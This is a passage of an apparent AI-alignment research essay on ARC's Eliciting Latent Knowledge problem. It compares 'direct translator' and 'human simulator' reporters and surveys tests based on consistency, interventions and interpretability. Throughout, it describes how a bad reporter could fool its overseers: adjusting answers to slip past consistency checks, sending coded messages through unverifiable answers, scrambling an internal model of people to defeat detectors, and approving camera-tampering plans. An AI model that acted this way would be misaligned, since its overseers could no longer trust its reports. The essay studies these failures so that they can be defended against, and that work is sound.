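The distinction can also make no difference because of what the predictor has to predict. Suppose it forecasts only the reports that guards write at the end of each shift, not camera footage. If the guards write "diamond present" whenever they think it is there, and nothing corrects them, tracking the diamond separately from the guards' beliefs does not improve the forecasts. The predictor might have one variable that we could call either "diamond present" or "guard thinks diamond present". A reporter that read this variable would count as both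 a direct translator and a human simulator. But if an auditor sometimes examines the diamond and later reports record the result, tracking the diamond itself helps the predictor forecast those reports.

Language models are somewhere between these two cases. They learn from human writing, which often repeats common mistakes but also includes reports of experiments, accidents and audits that proved someone wrong. A model's own estimate may therefore differ from popular belief much more on some subjects than on others. Even if the model shares the human concept of a diamond, the size of that difference depends on whether the truth affects the text the model has to predict.

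Where the truth does make a difference, shared concepts make the two reporters easier to define. We can point to one representation of "diamond in the room", rather than a long translation from atoms to diamonds, and ask whether the reporter gives its actual value or its value for a person who saw the video. Steele and colleagues' models come close to this for the colour of a cup. But a shared representation complicates causal tests, because changing it can change both answers. It may also leave the two reporters differing only in a small switch, and labels that are correct in every training case don't determine how that switch is set.

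## The objection that reporters lie on a continuum

Even if the direct translator and the human simulator are both clearly defined, few of the reporters that training produces may fit either definition. Critics who say that reporters lie on a continuum conclude that it makes little sense to ask which of the two a trained reporter is. Much of their evidence comes from ARC's own report, in which Christiano and colleagues answer each improved training method by describing a more capable bad reporter.

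### From one observer to the best human model

An example with invented numbers shows how these reporters differ. A thief has tampered with the camera in 1,000 recordings from the vault. In 900 of them, the thief used one of 100 exploits that people could think of, and each exploit appears in nine recordings. In each of the other 100, the thief used a different exploit that no human understands. The predictor detects the tampering every time. A reporter "flags" a recording if it reports tampering.

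ARC's original human simulator copies a human observer. If the observer thinks of three exploits and checks only for those, he has a 3% chance of finding the right exploit in each of the 900 recordings. A reporter that copies him flags about 27 of them.

To improve the training data, the builder can have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what happened. In ARC's example, the operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, so training now penalizes a reporter that copies the observer.

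However, the operator still thinks in human concepts and could explain the plan to the observer. A reporter can therefore match the operator's labels by checking for every exploit that a person could think of, which would flag 900 recordings. Many intermediate reporters check for only some of these exploits, and one that checks for k of them flags 9k recordings.

Christiano and colleagues accept that perfect inference isn't feasible. If an operator encrypted a message, for example, an observer might need impossibly long to decipher it. Their improved reporter makes the best inference it can, and they argue that it would do as well in training as the direct translator. If the predictor correctly predicts that the operator's tampering will leave the video looking normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the reporter should be able to identify it too.

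This reporter still misses exploits that depend on principles people don't know. ARC imagines an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. A human operator could carry out such an attack only by accident and would be as surprised as the observer, so the operator's labels wouldn't reveal it.

The builder next proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that explaining a subject can take more computation than predicting it. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, and within that limit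 people might not learn everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then makes the best inference it can in the best model that people could reach. If the assistants had made 60 of the 100 unknown exploits understandable, this reporter would flag up to 960 recordings.

| Reporter | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|
| Copies an observer who checks 3 exploits | 27 |
| Copies an observer who checks 50 exploits | 450 |
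| Ideal inference with human concepts | 900 |
| Ideal inference with the concepts people could reach with AI help | 960 |
| Direct translator for a predictor that recognises every case | 1,000 |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still calls the improved reporters "human simulators" for convenience, although they no longer give the answer that any actual person would give. In its prize results, ARC also applies the name to a model that simulates the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. ARC acknowledges that such a reporter might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might get every question right. If it did get every question right, it would give the same answers as a direct translator for a predictor that is always right.

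### Knowing more without reporting more

Two other reporters from ARC's work are harder to place in this table. One uses a model whose size is between the human's and the predictor's. It appears in a discussion of consistency checks, which look for suspicious patterns across many of a reporter's answers.

In the earlier example of the suspicious memory accesses, the human simulator gives tampering and a safe diamond a 25% chance each, but gives both together only a 0.5% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. The human simulator treats them as alternatives because either one would explain why the diamond looks safe on camera. The direct translator treats them as independent in this example, so trainers could penalise the negative correlation.

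A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by adjusting its answers to hide the correlation. The direction of the adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Running the predictor on many inputs would settle this, but would take a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an intermediate model could settle it with much less. If the human's model has size N, the intermediate one might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Assuming that computation is proportional to size, running the intermediate model 1,000 times would take 2,000N units of computation, or one part in 500 million of what it takes to run the predictor once.

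Such a reporter would have learned that people are wrong about the memory accesses, but it would use this knowledge to make its answers more convincing rather than more accurate. ARC offers only a rough sketch of this strategy, but the sketch is a good reason not to assume that a more knowledgeable reporter is closer to the direct translator. Another reporter might answer directly from the intermediate model, and it could well flag more recordings than a person would.

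The other reporter comes from the Alignment Research Center's prize results. Some entrants had proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator's answers depend only on what people would see. ARC replied that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed. Such a reporter would compute which possible worlds a person would consider compatible with the video, and how likely the person would think each one. It would then use the seed to pick one and answer every question as though that world were real.

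Suppose an observer who finds no exploit still thinks there is a 5% chance of tampering. Of the 1,000 tampered recordings, a reporter that samples from his beliefs flags about 76, which are the 27 he would have caught and about 49 of the other 973. But it also flags about 50 of every 1,000 recordings of an untouched vault, because the additional flags are random. Anyone who counted only the tampering it caught would rank it above the observer, although it is no better at recognising tampering.

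Random sampling can make a reporter's answers informative about the wrong thing. Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI to guess the predictor's activations. ARC pointed out that the two could agree on a code, and the reporter could then send messages through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. People often can't check whether someone has tampered with the camera either, so a "yes" to that question might carry information about the predictor's state but none about tampering.

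### One scale or several

The table makes the reporters look as though they lie on one line, but they differ in at least three ways.

- Inference effort: how many explanations the reporter considers. This separates the observer who checks three exploits from ideal inference with the same concepts.
- Available concepts: which explanations it could consider at all. AI help adds 60 exploits here.
- Source of information: whether it uses the predictor's own estimate of what happened, or starts again from the video and the actions.

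A reporter can be closer to the direct translator in one respect and further from it in another. Suppose an expert understands all 200 exploits but has time to check only three, chosen at random. She has a 1.5% chance of finding the right one in each recording, so she flags 15 of the 1,000. The ordinary observer, who knows half as many exploits, flags 27. The expert has better concepts but catches less tampering, so it is not obvious which of them is nearer to the direct translator.

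A reporter's source of information is separate from how much effort it makes and how good its concepts are. A reporter could keep improving its own inference without ever using the predictor's estimate. It could also use that estimate for only part of an answer, for instance by taking the thief's position from the predictor and then guessing, as a person would, what the thief was carrying. Reporters therefore vary along several dimensions, and we can say that one is closer to the direct translator than another only if it is at least as close on all of them.

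### Direct on some questions and a simulator on others

A reporter can also behave differently from question to question. One way to describe this is to replace the Bayes nets with *question nets*. A question net has a node for every question an agent could ask, and each node holds the agent's beliefs about the answer. Arrows lead to each node from the questions the agent would need to answer first. For example, "Is the diamond in the vault?" depends on "Where is the diamond?" and "Where are the vault's walls?"

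The reporter builds its question net on top of the predictor's. It needs a node for every question that people can ask, and it can also have nodes about people. Its net therefore includes both of these questions:

- Is the diamond in the vault?
- How would a person who had seen the predicted video answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

When someone asks the first question, a direct translator gives the value of the first node and a human simulator gives the value of the second. Both nodes can exist in the same reporter, and the definitions depend only on which value it gives, so we can classify a reporter one question at a time. The same reporter might be a direct translator when asked about the diamond but a human simulator when asked whether the guards are safe.

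Choosing one of the two nodes for each of 20 questions gives 2²⁰ possible reporters, or just over a million. Only two of these are the pure types. Most pairs of the others have no natural order, because each reporter is direct on some question where the other is not. A reporter could also use other nodes, such as one for what a particular expert would say. Or it might be right on simple questions but give answers on complicated ones that match neither the predictor's estimate nor anyone's opinion.

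A reporter might even switch between direct translation and human simulation on the same question. The Alignment Research Center describes how this could happen when training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, starting with one so simple that direct translation is easy. They hope that each reporter will need only a small update to keep up with the next predictor. But a predictor might start to represent some things in an entirely new way. For example, a model of the Game of Life that had tracked gliders might begin to track individual cells as well. A direct translator would then need a complete second translation, even if the predictor hardly used the new representation at first. It could be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part.

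The result would be a mixed reporter that translates whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulates a person for the rest. Its behaviour would depend on the predictor's internal format, which nobody could tell from the question or the video. Christiano and colleagues describe another mixed reporter, which answers "yes" as soon as it can tell that the diamond will be safe or that a person will think so.

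### Training a model on a range of evaluators

The continuum also suggests a training method. Researchers might teach a model how its answers should change with the quality of the evaluator, then ask it to answer for an evaluator better than any in its training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tests a version of this idea. Each training example has a label describing who is judging the answer and how. When people use the model, they give it a label describing an ideal evaluator.

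In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biased political writing. Each training example had a label describing one of four kinds of evaluator, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Examples with a progressive label contained good answers to progressive requests and weak answers to conservative ones, and examples with a conservative label contained the reverse. The researchers then tested the model with a new label, "UNBIASED", on 1,350 new pairs of requests for opposite sides of an issue. Another language model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally good.

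In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It was trained by reinforcement learning, earning 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for accepting one, where s measured how easily the evaluator could be flattered. During training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave s as a percentage of the maximum. In the test, the label was 0%.

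Both experiments compared the method against training without labels and against training on shuffled labels. The last row of the table shows the original model without this training.

| Training | Even-handed on politics | Wrongly agreed about a sum | Judged the sum correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
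| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

Shuffled labels gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the labels' meaning rather than the extra text. In the arithmetic test, the model agreed with more wrong answers as the researchers changed the label to describe evaluators who were easier to flatter. A single network can therefore learn a range of evaluators and switch between them, which fits the view that reporters lie on a continuum.

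The results are less persuasive as evidence that a model can extrapolate beyond the evaluators it has seen. In the political experiment, the original model was the most even-handed, so the experiment shows that labels can limit the damage from biased training, but not that they can produce better answers than the original model's. In the arithmetic experiment, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, which was true for half of the training range. The model could therefore succeed at 0% by doing what had earned the most at 50%. The researchers also used a label from the supposedly unseen range to choose which version of the model to keep. Six of the nine training runs learned to follow the label well and three did not, a split that the averages hide.

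The bigger difference between these experiments and the vault is that people can check one-digit addition, but not every case of tampering. Suppose we trained a reporter on the tampering cases, with labels such as "This evaluator checks 3 exploits" and "This evaluator checks all 100". If we asked it to answer for an evaluator who never misses tampering, it might flag all 1,000 recordings. But it might also answer as the most thorough possible human would and flag only 900. Nothing in the training data would favour the first interpretation.

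The Alignment Research Center had raised this problem in its prize results. Entrants had proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), hoping that the model would generalise to the truth. ARC objected that it might instead learn to simulate some later evaluator, H(M), who could still miss some tampering. Tagging each example with its evaluator's number would make it harder for the model to rely on a single H(M). But the simplest way to predict all the tagged data might be to simulate how the researchers produced it, and a model that did this could behave badly when given a number that they could never have produced.

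*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a similar worry about labels that the model rates as implausible. It tentatively argues that a model has reason to use the labels because they carry information about the evaluator that it would otherwise be uncertain about. The experiments can't settle the matter because they measured only behaviour. A model that follows the label "0%" could be using its own calculation of the sum or imitating a strict teacher.

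### What a reporter leaves out

The best reply to the objection is that two things can be well defined even if many others lie between them. It is clear what full and empty glasses are, for example, although most glasses are neither. The reply is sound, but a critic could still object that a definition is of little use if no real reporter meets it.

A better version of the reply asks whether the reporter is leaving out something that the predictor has worked out. That is what we need to know to decide whether to trust the vault, rather than which name suits the reporter. This question is close to ARC's test of whether a reporter knows better than its answer. In the example, the reporter that copies the observer leaves out 973 cases of tampering, ideal inference with human concepts leaves out 100, and AI help reduces this to 40. All three fail the test, and whether the reporter left out the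 tampering has a definite answer for any particular recording.

This makes ARC's loose use of "human simulator" easier to defend. The improved reporters differ greatly, but each would approve a plan that used an exploit outside its concepts. A search through many action sequences could find such a plan even if it were rare, so a reporter that flags 960 of 1,000 recordings may not be much safer than one that flags 900.

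Accuracy alone can't tell us what a reporter leaves out. Here are three reporters that each flag 900 of the 1,000 recordings:

| Reporter | What its predictor recognises | Tampering it misses | Known tampering it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator for a weaker predictor | The 900 cases that use human exploits | The 100 cases nobody understands | 0 |
| Ideal inference with human concepts | All 1,000 cases | The 100 cases nobody understands | 100 |
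| Mixed reporter | All 1,000 cases | 97 cases with human exploits and 3 others | 100 |

The mixed reporter translates in 897 cases and copies the observer in the other 103. Of these, 100 involve exploits people could think of, so it catches three more.

The direct translator and the ideal reasoner give the same answer on every recording, but only the direct translator reports everything its predictor has inferred. Improving the direct translator would require a better predictor, which wouldn't help the ideal reasoner because it already has one and doesn't use what that predictor infers. We can't tell the two apart from their answers unless we also know what each predictor has inferred.

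The ideal reasoner and the mixed reporter both leave out 100 cases, but for different reasons. Better human concepts would help the ideal reasoner but do little for the mixed reporter, which mostly misses exploits that people could already have found. The mixed reporter's direct translation would also be worth recovering. Christiano and colleagues say they would be happy with a training method whose best reporter contained a direct translator, even if it sometimes answered in another way. They think this would solve the hardest part of the problem. If researchers could identify the reporter's other strategies, they might be able to remove them and keep the translator.

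Counting omissions therefore answers the objection without putting every reporter into one of two classes. It also moves some of the vagueness to the predictor, because we have to decide which facts the predictor has. Researchers have proposed a measure of this called *L-knowledge*. An agent has L-knowledge of an answer if it can run a program that always finds the right answer and whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most L. For example, a program of length 6 that takes 8 steps scores 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. Facts that the agent can look up directly have the lowest scores.

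On this measure, a fact doesn't suddenly become known at any particular value of L. A predictor that stores the diamond's coordinates needs only a short calculation to determine whether the diamond is in the vault. It might also store an encrypted file whose contents would take centuries to recover. Getting the diamond's location wrong would count as hiding information, but failing to report the file's contents hardly would. We might disagree about facts that take a moderate amount of calculation. But in the example, the predictor has already detected the tampering in all 1,000 recordings, so no reasonable choice of L would justify leaving it out of a report.

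## Telling the reporters apart by the variables they read

A direct translator for a weak predictor can give the same answers as an ideal human reasoner but get them from a different source. Some people who work on ELK think the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator" should refer to this structural difference. If they are right, researchers could test for it by finding out which internal variables a reporter uses.

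Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. It does not rule out a method that also examines the agent's internal computation, which is a reason to look beyond a reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues also think trainers probably need to consider how a reporter computes its answers.

### Reasoning alone or consulting the predictor

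On this view, a human simulator is one example of a reporter that works out the answer from the evidence instead of reading it from the predictor. Its reasoning resembles a person's, but it need not aim to please people, though its name can suggest that it does.

The argument starts from a version of ELK without a predictor. A network trained only on questions that people can answer may learn to answer similar questions, but its training doesn't teach it to answer much harder ones, even if it is honest. ELK adds a predictor because a network can learn to forecast camera footage without human labels. The predictor can therefore learn about kinds of tampering that no labeller understands. But this helps the reporter only if it uses what the predictor has learned. If translation is complicated, it may be simpler for the reporter to work out the answers itself.

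This suggests the following structural definitions:

- A direct translator's answer about a fact depends on the predictor's estimate of that fact, and not on what the predicted observations would lead someone to believe.
- A self-reasoning reporter draws its own conclusion from the inputs and the predicted observations.
- A human simulator is a self-reasoning reporter that draws the conclusion a person would.

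By these definitions, the improved reporters that use every human concept, or concepts people could learn with AI help, are also self-reasoning reporters, which helps explain why ARC groups them with the original human simulator. But the definitions don't rank reporters by accuracy, since a good self-reasoning reporter could be right more often than a direct translator for a poor predictor.

### Two meanings of "reads"

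A reporter could "read" a variable in two senses. In the wiring sense, it reads every variable it has access to. In the intervention sense, it reads a variable if changing that variable, with the others held fixed, changes its answer.

The discovery of Neptune, an example Friedl and colleagues use for a different purpose, shows why access matters. Astronomers calculated where Neptune should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from that position. The two answers were almost the same, but Galle's came from observing Neptune itself. In a causal influence diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision about what to report.

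However, a reporter's wiring shows only which variables it could use. Galle could have had the telescope and still copied the calculated position. Likewise, the SmartVault's reporter has access to the predictor's whole internal state whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator, so we need interventions to find out which variables it uses.

### A graph with four variables

Here is a small version of the vault, in which each variable is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

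- D: the diamond is in the room.
- T: someone has tampered with the camera so that it shows a diamond.
- V: the predicted video shows a diamond.
- H: a person who watches the video believes the diamond is in the room.

The video shows a diamond (V) if the diamond is there (D) or if someone has tampered with the camera (T), and the person believes the video (H). So D and T both cause V, and V causes H. The predictor has an internal variable for each of these. V stands for everything the person sees, so holding it fixed also means holding the actions and the early footage fixed.

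To separate the reporters, we have to change D while holding V fixed, or change V while holding D fixed. If we instead change D from 1 to 0 on a quiet night and let the predictor recompute the rest, the predicted video shows an empty pedestal and both reporters answer "No".

| Intervention | D | T | V | H | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
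| Set D to 0 and recompute the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Set D to 0 and hold V at 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Set V to 0 and hold D at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

The same test can measure how close a reporter is to each type. If a reporter gives a probability of 0.7 × D + 0.3 × H, changing D with V fixed moves its answer by 70 percentage points, and changing V with D fixed moves it by 30. The structural definition therefore allows a continuum of reporters between the two types.

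Researchers can run this test without knowing where the diamond is, but they must first find D and V in the network. They also have to limit the mappings they use to find these variables, because an unrestricted mapping can match a network to almost any graph. Even with the right variables, the results are hard to interpret in four kinds of case.

### Working out the answer again

A reporter that reads only the early footage and the actions has the same inputs as the predictor. With enough computation, it could repeat the predictor's work and arrive at D. It could also calculate V and then reason like a person to arrive at H, and it would read the same variables in both cases.

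Interventions on the predictor can mislead us here too. If a reporter has calculated its own copy of D, changing the predictor's D doesn't change the reporter's answer, so the reporter would fail the test even if its copy always matched the predictor's estimate.

Christiano and colleagues treat such a reporter as a direct translator in one of their training methods. In this method, the predictor uses random numbers to sample one possible course of events. The reporter receives the question, the actions, the early footage and those random numbers, and has to recompute anything else it needs. All reporters therefore have the same inputs and differ only in which quantities they compute on the way to an answer. To test a reporter, we would have to find the copy of D inside it and change that copy. The structural definition has to treat the predictor and the reporter as a single network.

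Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize contest hoped to avoid the problem by restricting which activations the reporter could read, for example to a small, fixed set for each question. ARC replied that a predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. It might keep a list of claims in an internal language and store each claim wherever there was room, depending on what it had detected earlier.

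Another idea was to give many reporters different random sets of activations, in the hope that some sets would be enough for translation but not for simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose that translation needs 1,000 particular activations and simulation needs three others. To have a 37% chance of including all 1,000, we would have to include each activation with 99.9% probability. The three that simulation needs would then all be included 99.7% of the time.

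A third idea was to compress the predictor's state until another network could no longer reconstruct the video from it. But the compressor could simulate a person and store only what that person would believe, which would remove V but keep H. ARC was not sure that such a compressor would be computationally feasible, and acknowledged that the proposal makes a bad reporter's task harder.

### When belief is settled before the truth

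Christiano and colleagues also tried to use the order in which the predictor computes its variables. *Upstream* variables come earlier in the computation and *downstream* variables come later. The predicted video is furthest downstream, because the predictor doesn't need to compute anything after it. A direct translator needs D, which the predictor computes on the way to the video, but a human simulator seems to need the video.

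They therefore consider penalising reporters for depending on downstream variables. The reporter chooses which activations to read, and the penalty is the total computation the predictor needs to produce them. This is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer of the network and preferring those attached to earlier layers.

On its own, this penalty would favour a reporter that reads only the inputs and repeats the predictor's work. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues also penalise the reporter's own computation. They apply this second penalty to each question separately, so training favours the reporter with the lowest average penalty.

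In their example, a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in the vault, using one unit of computation per simulated minute, and that the theft happens at minute 20 and the screen rips at minute 50. If we ignore the reporter's own computation, the direct translator can answer "No" after 20 units. The human simulator's answer depends on whether the video will contain a clue, so it needs at least 50 units, and all 60 if the screen never rips.

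However, a reporter can follow the predictor's computation from the beginning and stop as soon as it has a good enough argument for an answer, perhaps from a faster but less accurate simulation. Ideally, it would answer "Yes" only when it had found an argument that the diamond is in the room. But it can sometimes stop earlier if it also accepts an argument that a person will believe the diamond is there. The result is a *disjunctive reporter*, which answers "Yes" if the diamond is in the room or a person will believe it is.

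Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very competent robber who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Before he goes near the diamond, he tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and he leaves no clue that a person could notice. At that point, the predictor may not have computed whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that no one will believe he has. The disjunctive reporter therefore answers "Yes" at once, which is wrong if he goes on to steal the diamond.

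Training can favour this reporter even if every label is correct. Suppose the robber finishes tampering at minute 5 and decides what to do at minute 20. In some training cases he leaves without the diamond, so people correctly label the answer "Yes". The direct translator uses 20 units of computation and the disjunctive reporter uses 5. If this happens in one training case out of 100, the average saving is 0.15 units per question, so searching for such shortcuts is worthwhile if the search uses less than that. With a very large predictor, each additional variable takes so much computation that even a small chance of stopping early can justify a long search.

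The SmartVault could also do the tampering itself. If early tampering makes the reporter answer that the diamond is safe, a search for plans that get this answer may find plans that start with tampering.

The disjunctive reporter also shows why a single intervention isn't enough. Here are the answers for every combination of D and V:

| D | V | Direct translator | Human simulator | Disjunctive reporter |
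|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |

If we hold V at 1 and change D, the disjunctive reporter looks like a human simulator because its answer stays the same. If we hold V at 0, it looks like a direct translator because its answer changes. We need to test all four combinations of V and D to identify it.

Some prize entrants proposed different penalties, such as one for the number of variables a reporter reads. ARC found that these penalties fail in almost the same way, because a reporter sometimes needs fewer activations to determine what a person will believe than to determine the truth. Christiano and colleagues would still try the downstream penalty in practice, partly because the disjunctive reporter contains a direct translator that people might be able to extract.

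### One feature behind both estimates

In the graph, H depends only on V, but a real predictor might take a shortcut. Suppose it has an upstream feature, U, for "the vault door stays shut". If the door stays shut, the diamond is probably safe and a person will probably believe it is safe, so the predictor could use U to estimate both D and H before it has worked out the video.

If a researcher mistook U for D, a human simulator could look like a direct translator. Changing U while holding V fixed would change H directly, so a human simulator that borrowed H from the predictor would change its answer. This is a realistic worry, because the language models that Steele and colleagues studied used the same activations for the colour of a cup and for someone's belief about its colour.

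Holding H fixed as well would solve the problem if we could find H. We could also look at what else a variable affects. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a neuron's relationships to other neurons might show whether it represents a diamond or a person's belief in one. Changing D should change the predicted reading of the scale under the pedestal, while changing H should not. U might pass this test too, because an open door also makes an empty pedestal more likely. We would therefore have to make the change after the paths to D and H separate. If they never separate, the predictor has only one estimate, and there is no difference between the reporters to find.

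### States that never occur

Setting D to 0 while holding V at 1 can produce a state in which the diamond is gone, nobody has tampered with the camera, and the video still shows a diamond. The predictor would never reach this state by itself, and we have little idea what a reporter would output for it.

Two reporters could check the state for this contradiction. The cautious translator reports D, but if it finds the contradiction, it reports what the video shows instead. The suspicious simulator reports what the video shows, but if it finds the contradiction, it answers "No".

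| D | T | V | Can it occur naturally? | Cautious translator | Suspicious simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | No |

In natural states, each reporter behaves as its name suggests. But if we start from the first row and force the state in the last row, each looks like the other type.

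Christiano and colleagues describe a related reporter that could avoid a penalty they had considered for reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, so rearranging those nodes would turn its answers into gibberish. A human simulator would be unaffected as long as the predictor represented the videos in the same way. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like, making a random spot check before each answer, and giving nonsense if anything had changed. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's internal variables without translating any of them.

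A better test starts with a case where someone has already tampered with the camera. Then V is 1 whether or not the diamond is there, so we can change D without creating a contradiction in the graph. The cautious translator's answer changes from "Yes" to "No", while the suspicious simulator's answer stays "Yes". But training a predictor only on footage does little to make it track the diamond once the diamond no longer affects the footage. The test therefore works best when the diamond's location will affect the footage later, for example because the screen is going to rip.

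We could also change V without changing the activations. ARC describes a thief who steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a false picture. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the tenth, it takes about 0.002 seconds and goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The diamond is gone every time, so a direct translator always answers "No" when asked whether it is still there, but a human simulator switches from "No" to "Yes" on the tenth attempt.

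ARC doubts this would work as a general training penalty on sudden changes. Trainers would have to know when two situations were nearly the same, and similar activations don't guarantee that they are. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" greatly changes a sentence's meaning while barely changing its wording. Researchers who stage the thefts don't need to compare activations, but they can stage only the kinds of tampering they understand.

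Intervention tests also become less reliable if trainers reward reporters for passing them. In one proposal, trainers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter change one answer. They let the predictor recompute everything downstream, and a person checks whether the reporter's other answers make sense. If the change was supposed to remove the diamond without altering the video, the person knows that the diamond is gone, but a human simulator that uses only the video lacks that information. However, the reporter could learn to treat a few activations as a message, so that a tiny change to them means "answer as though the diamond has gone". It could then pass by simulating a person who had received this message, without using the predictor's estimate of whether the diamond is there.

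### Looking for a model of people in the reporter

Some prize entrants proposed examining the reporter. A human simulator has to reason like a person, so it may contain a model of human belief that a direct translator doesn't need. In a proposal called *mind-blindness*, trainers build a network that predicts what people will believe. They then train a detector to predict that network's activations from the reporter's, and train the reporter to answer questions correctly while making the detector fail.

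Other versions would measure how much we have to change a reporter before it predicts human behaviour well, or look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model of people. All of them have to distinguish predicting people from answering correctly. To do this, ARC suggests using cases where people are unsure of the answer, or asking how confident people are.

ARC objects that a reporter could contain a scrambled human simulator. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be rewritten so that others can run it but learn almost nothing else from it. Much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposed detectors. If the direct translator takes 500 pages to describe, the human simulator takes 100 and the scrambling adds 50, the scrambled simulator is still 350 pages shorter than the translator. A training method that rewards short reporters and penalises detectable models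 of people would produce the scrambled simulator.

Failing to find a model of people is therefore weak evidence of direct translation, especially after training that rewards hiding such a model. Finding one doesn't prove simulation either, because a direct translator needs some access to people's beliefs to answer "What does the guard think?" and could still use D when the question is about the diamond. We again have to change H while holding D fixed to see whether the model of people affects the answer about the diamond.

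### What each result would justify

Suppose a reporter's answer changes with D but not with V or H, in all the relevant combinations and in states that occur naturally. We could then conclude that, for this question and similar inputs, its answer depends on the variable we identified as D and not on what a person would believe. If we also had good evidence that this variable is the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is, we could call the reporter a direct translator on those inputs. We still could not conclude that the estimate is correct, or that the reporter would use it for other questions or unfamiliar kinds of tampering.

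A reporter can pass a long series of tests and still fail in dangerous cases. If it passes 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of similar cases. But if the SmartVault's search goes through a million plans, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures, and the search may favour the plans on which the reporter fails.

To extend a positive result to new plans, we would need to know why the reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues give an example: if a diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it is probably still there after 11. The predictor might have one neuron for the diamond's presence at each time and a strong connection between the two. A direct translator's answers would then be consistent because of the predictor's structure, while a human simulator's would be consistent because it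 searches for a story that a person would find plausible.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), takes up this idea. ARC hopes for a kind of explanation weaker than a proof, and doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex predictor's weights that diamonds usually stay where they are. It says it does not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". One candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent.

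If changing D leaves the answer the same, we can conclude less. The reporter might be a human simulator, but we might also have changed the wrong variable or missed a second copy of the right one. In Othello-GPT, later layers could restore a disc that researchers had changed in only one layer. The reporter might also have computed D itself, or the predictor might have no estimate of D.

To show that a reporter reasons for itself, we need to find that its answer changes with V when D is fixed. Even then, it may not reason like a human. To find out, we would have to check whether it makes the mistakes a person would, such as overlooking the suspicious memory accesses. But we can decide whether to rely on it without settling that, because if its answer changes from "No" to "Yes" when only the predicted video changes, then tampering that produces the same change in the video could fool it.

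## What has been found when researchers look inside

Researchers have looked for the relevant variables mostly in language models that give false answers or keep secrets. None of the experiments below covers every combination of truth and visible evidence, but several test part of the distinction.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer questions with two possible answers correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". They therefore knew both the correct answer and the mistaken one. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 12 + 34 = 46 and accepts 12 + 34 = 56. In another task, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They made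 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Bob stands in for a person with false beliefs. The correct answer and the model's output differ on Bob's prompts but are the same on Alice's. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the output, just as a reporter trained on easy cases could become either a direct translator or a human simulator.

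The measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The floor in the table comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The last column shows how much of the gap between floor and ceiling the best method recovered.

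| Training prompts | Test prompts | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
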